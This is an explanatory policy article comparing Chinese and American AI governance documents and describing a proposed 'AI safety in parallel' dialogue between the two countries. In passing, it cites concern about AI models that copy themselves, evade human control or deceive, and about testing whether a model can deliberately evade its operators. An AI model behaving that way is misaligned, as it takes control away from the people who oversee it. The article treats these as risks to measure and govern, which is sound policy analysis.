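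Researchers read each document in its original language and marked every passage about a risk or a method of governing AI, using categories adapted from the AGORA archive. This produced 430 quotations. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed in each category and settled their differences by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, scholars and the public |
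| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that people can't interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

China and the United States agree most on subjects that few people would dispute, such as the need for reliable AI. Agreement is moderate on dangerous capabilities, which matter more for loss of control. Chemical and biological weapons were a concern in both countries, but CAICT tested for hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, grouped with gambling and pornography. In American documents, the question was whether a model made a weapon easier to build than a web search would. Chinese documents expressed some concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control,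 but American documents discussed this far more widely.

Governments can also agree on a method but want it for different purposes. Both countries wanted AI models tested before release, but the Chinese tests mostly checked for politically sensitive answers.

The results quickly became outdated. The researchers collected the documents five months before TC260 published the first version of the Framework, so a new comparison would probably find more Chinese concern about loss of control. The American side of the comparison relied heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. The researchers didn't calculate how consistently different people would code the same passage. They also caution that talks wouldn't necessarily be most useful in the areas where the two countries agree.

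The study recommended that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities relevant to national security and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. Bessent's 2026 agenda was very similar, though there is no sign that it came from the study.

### Safety in parallel

Two months after the Beijing summit, Sheehan (2026) proposed a modest aim for the dialogue, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would reduce the dangers of its own AI because doing so serves its own security, whatever the other does. The talks would help each side do this better and see what the other was doing.

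The countries could share methods for testing whether a model can design new pathogens or deliberately evade its operators. Such exchanges are risky because knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. If technical details were too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

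The proposal doesn't depend on trust. The Americans can't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger seriously, but they can often tell from a long conversation whether the other side has thought about the problem and worked on safeguards. Without that information, each government may assume that the other is ignoring safety and feel pressure to do the same.

Sheehan insists that the dialogue must not become a bargain in which China promises more safety in return for chips, because a half-hearted concession won't solve a hard technical problem. He would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only such a bargain. The September arrangement makes it harder to keep safety separate from chips, since China placed the AI dialogue inside its trade consultations. Xi has also repeatedly linked cooperation on AI to complaints about American restrictions.

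Chris McGuire, a former American security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, has doubts about the talks in general. He said the limited results in September might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, which is a large part of what Sheehan hopes for. Bessent's position is a greater obstacle, because he calls Chinese models dangerous and says the best American defence is to stay ahead. He may therefore be reluctant to share anything that helps Chinese developers.

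People who want a treaty can object that parallel efforts do nothing to slow the race and leave each country exposed to the other's mistakes. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough and would then have to change quickly. He sees binding agreements as a bonus, since neither government seems ready for them.

Parallel safety also needs each government to act on what it learns. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could use an American test for deception immediately, but no Chinese rule would require DeepSeek or Moonshot to run it before releasing a model.
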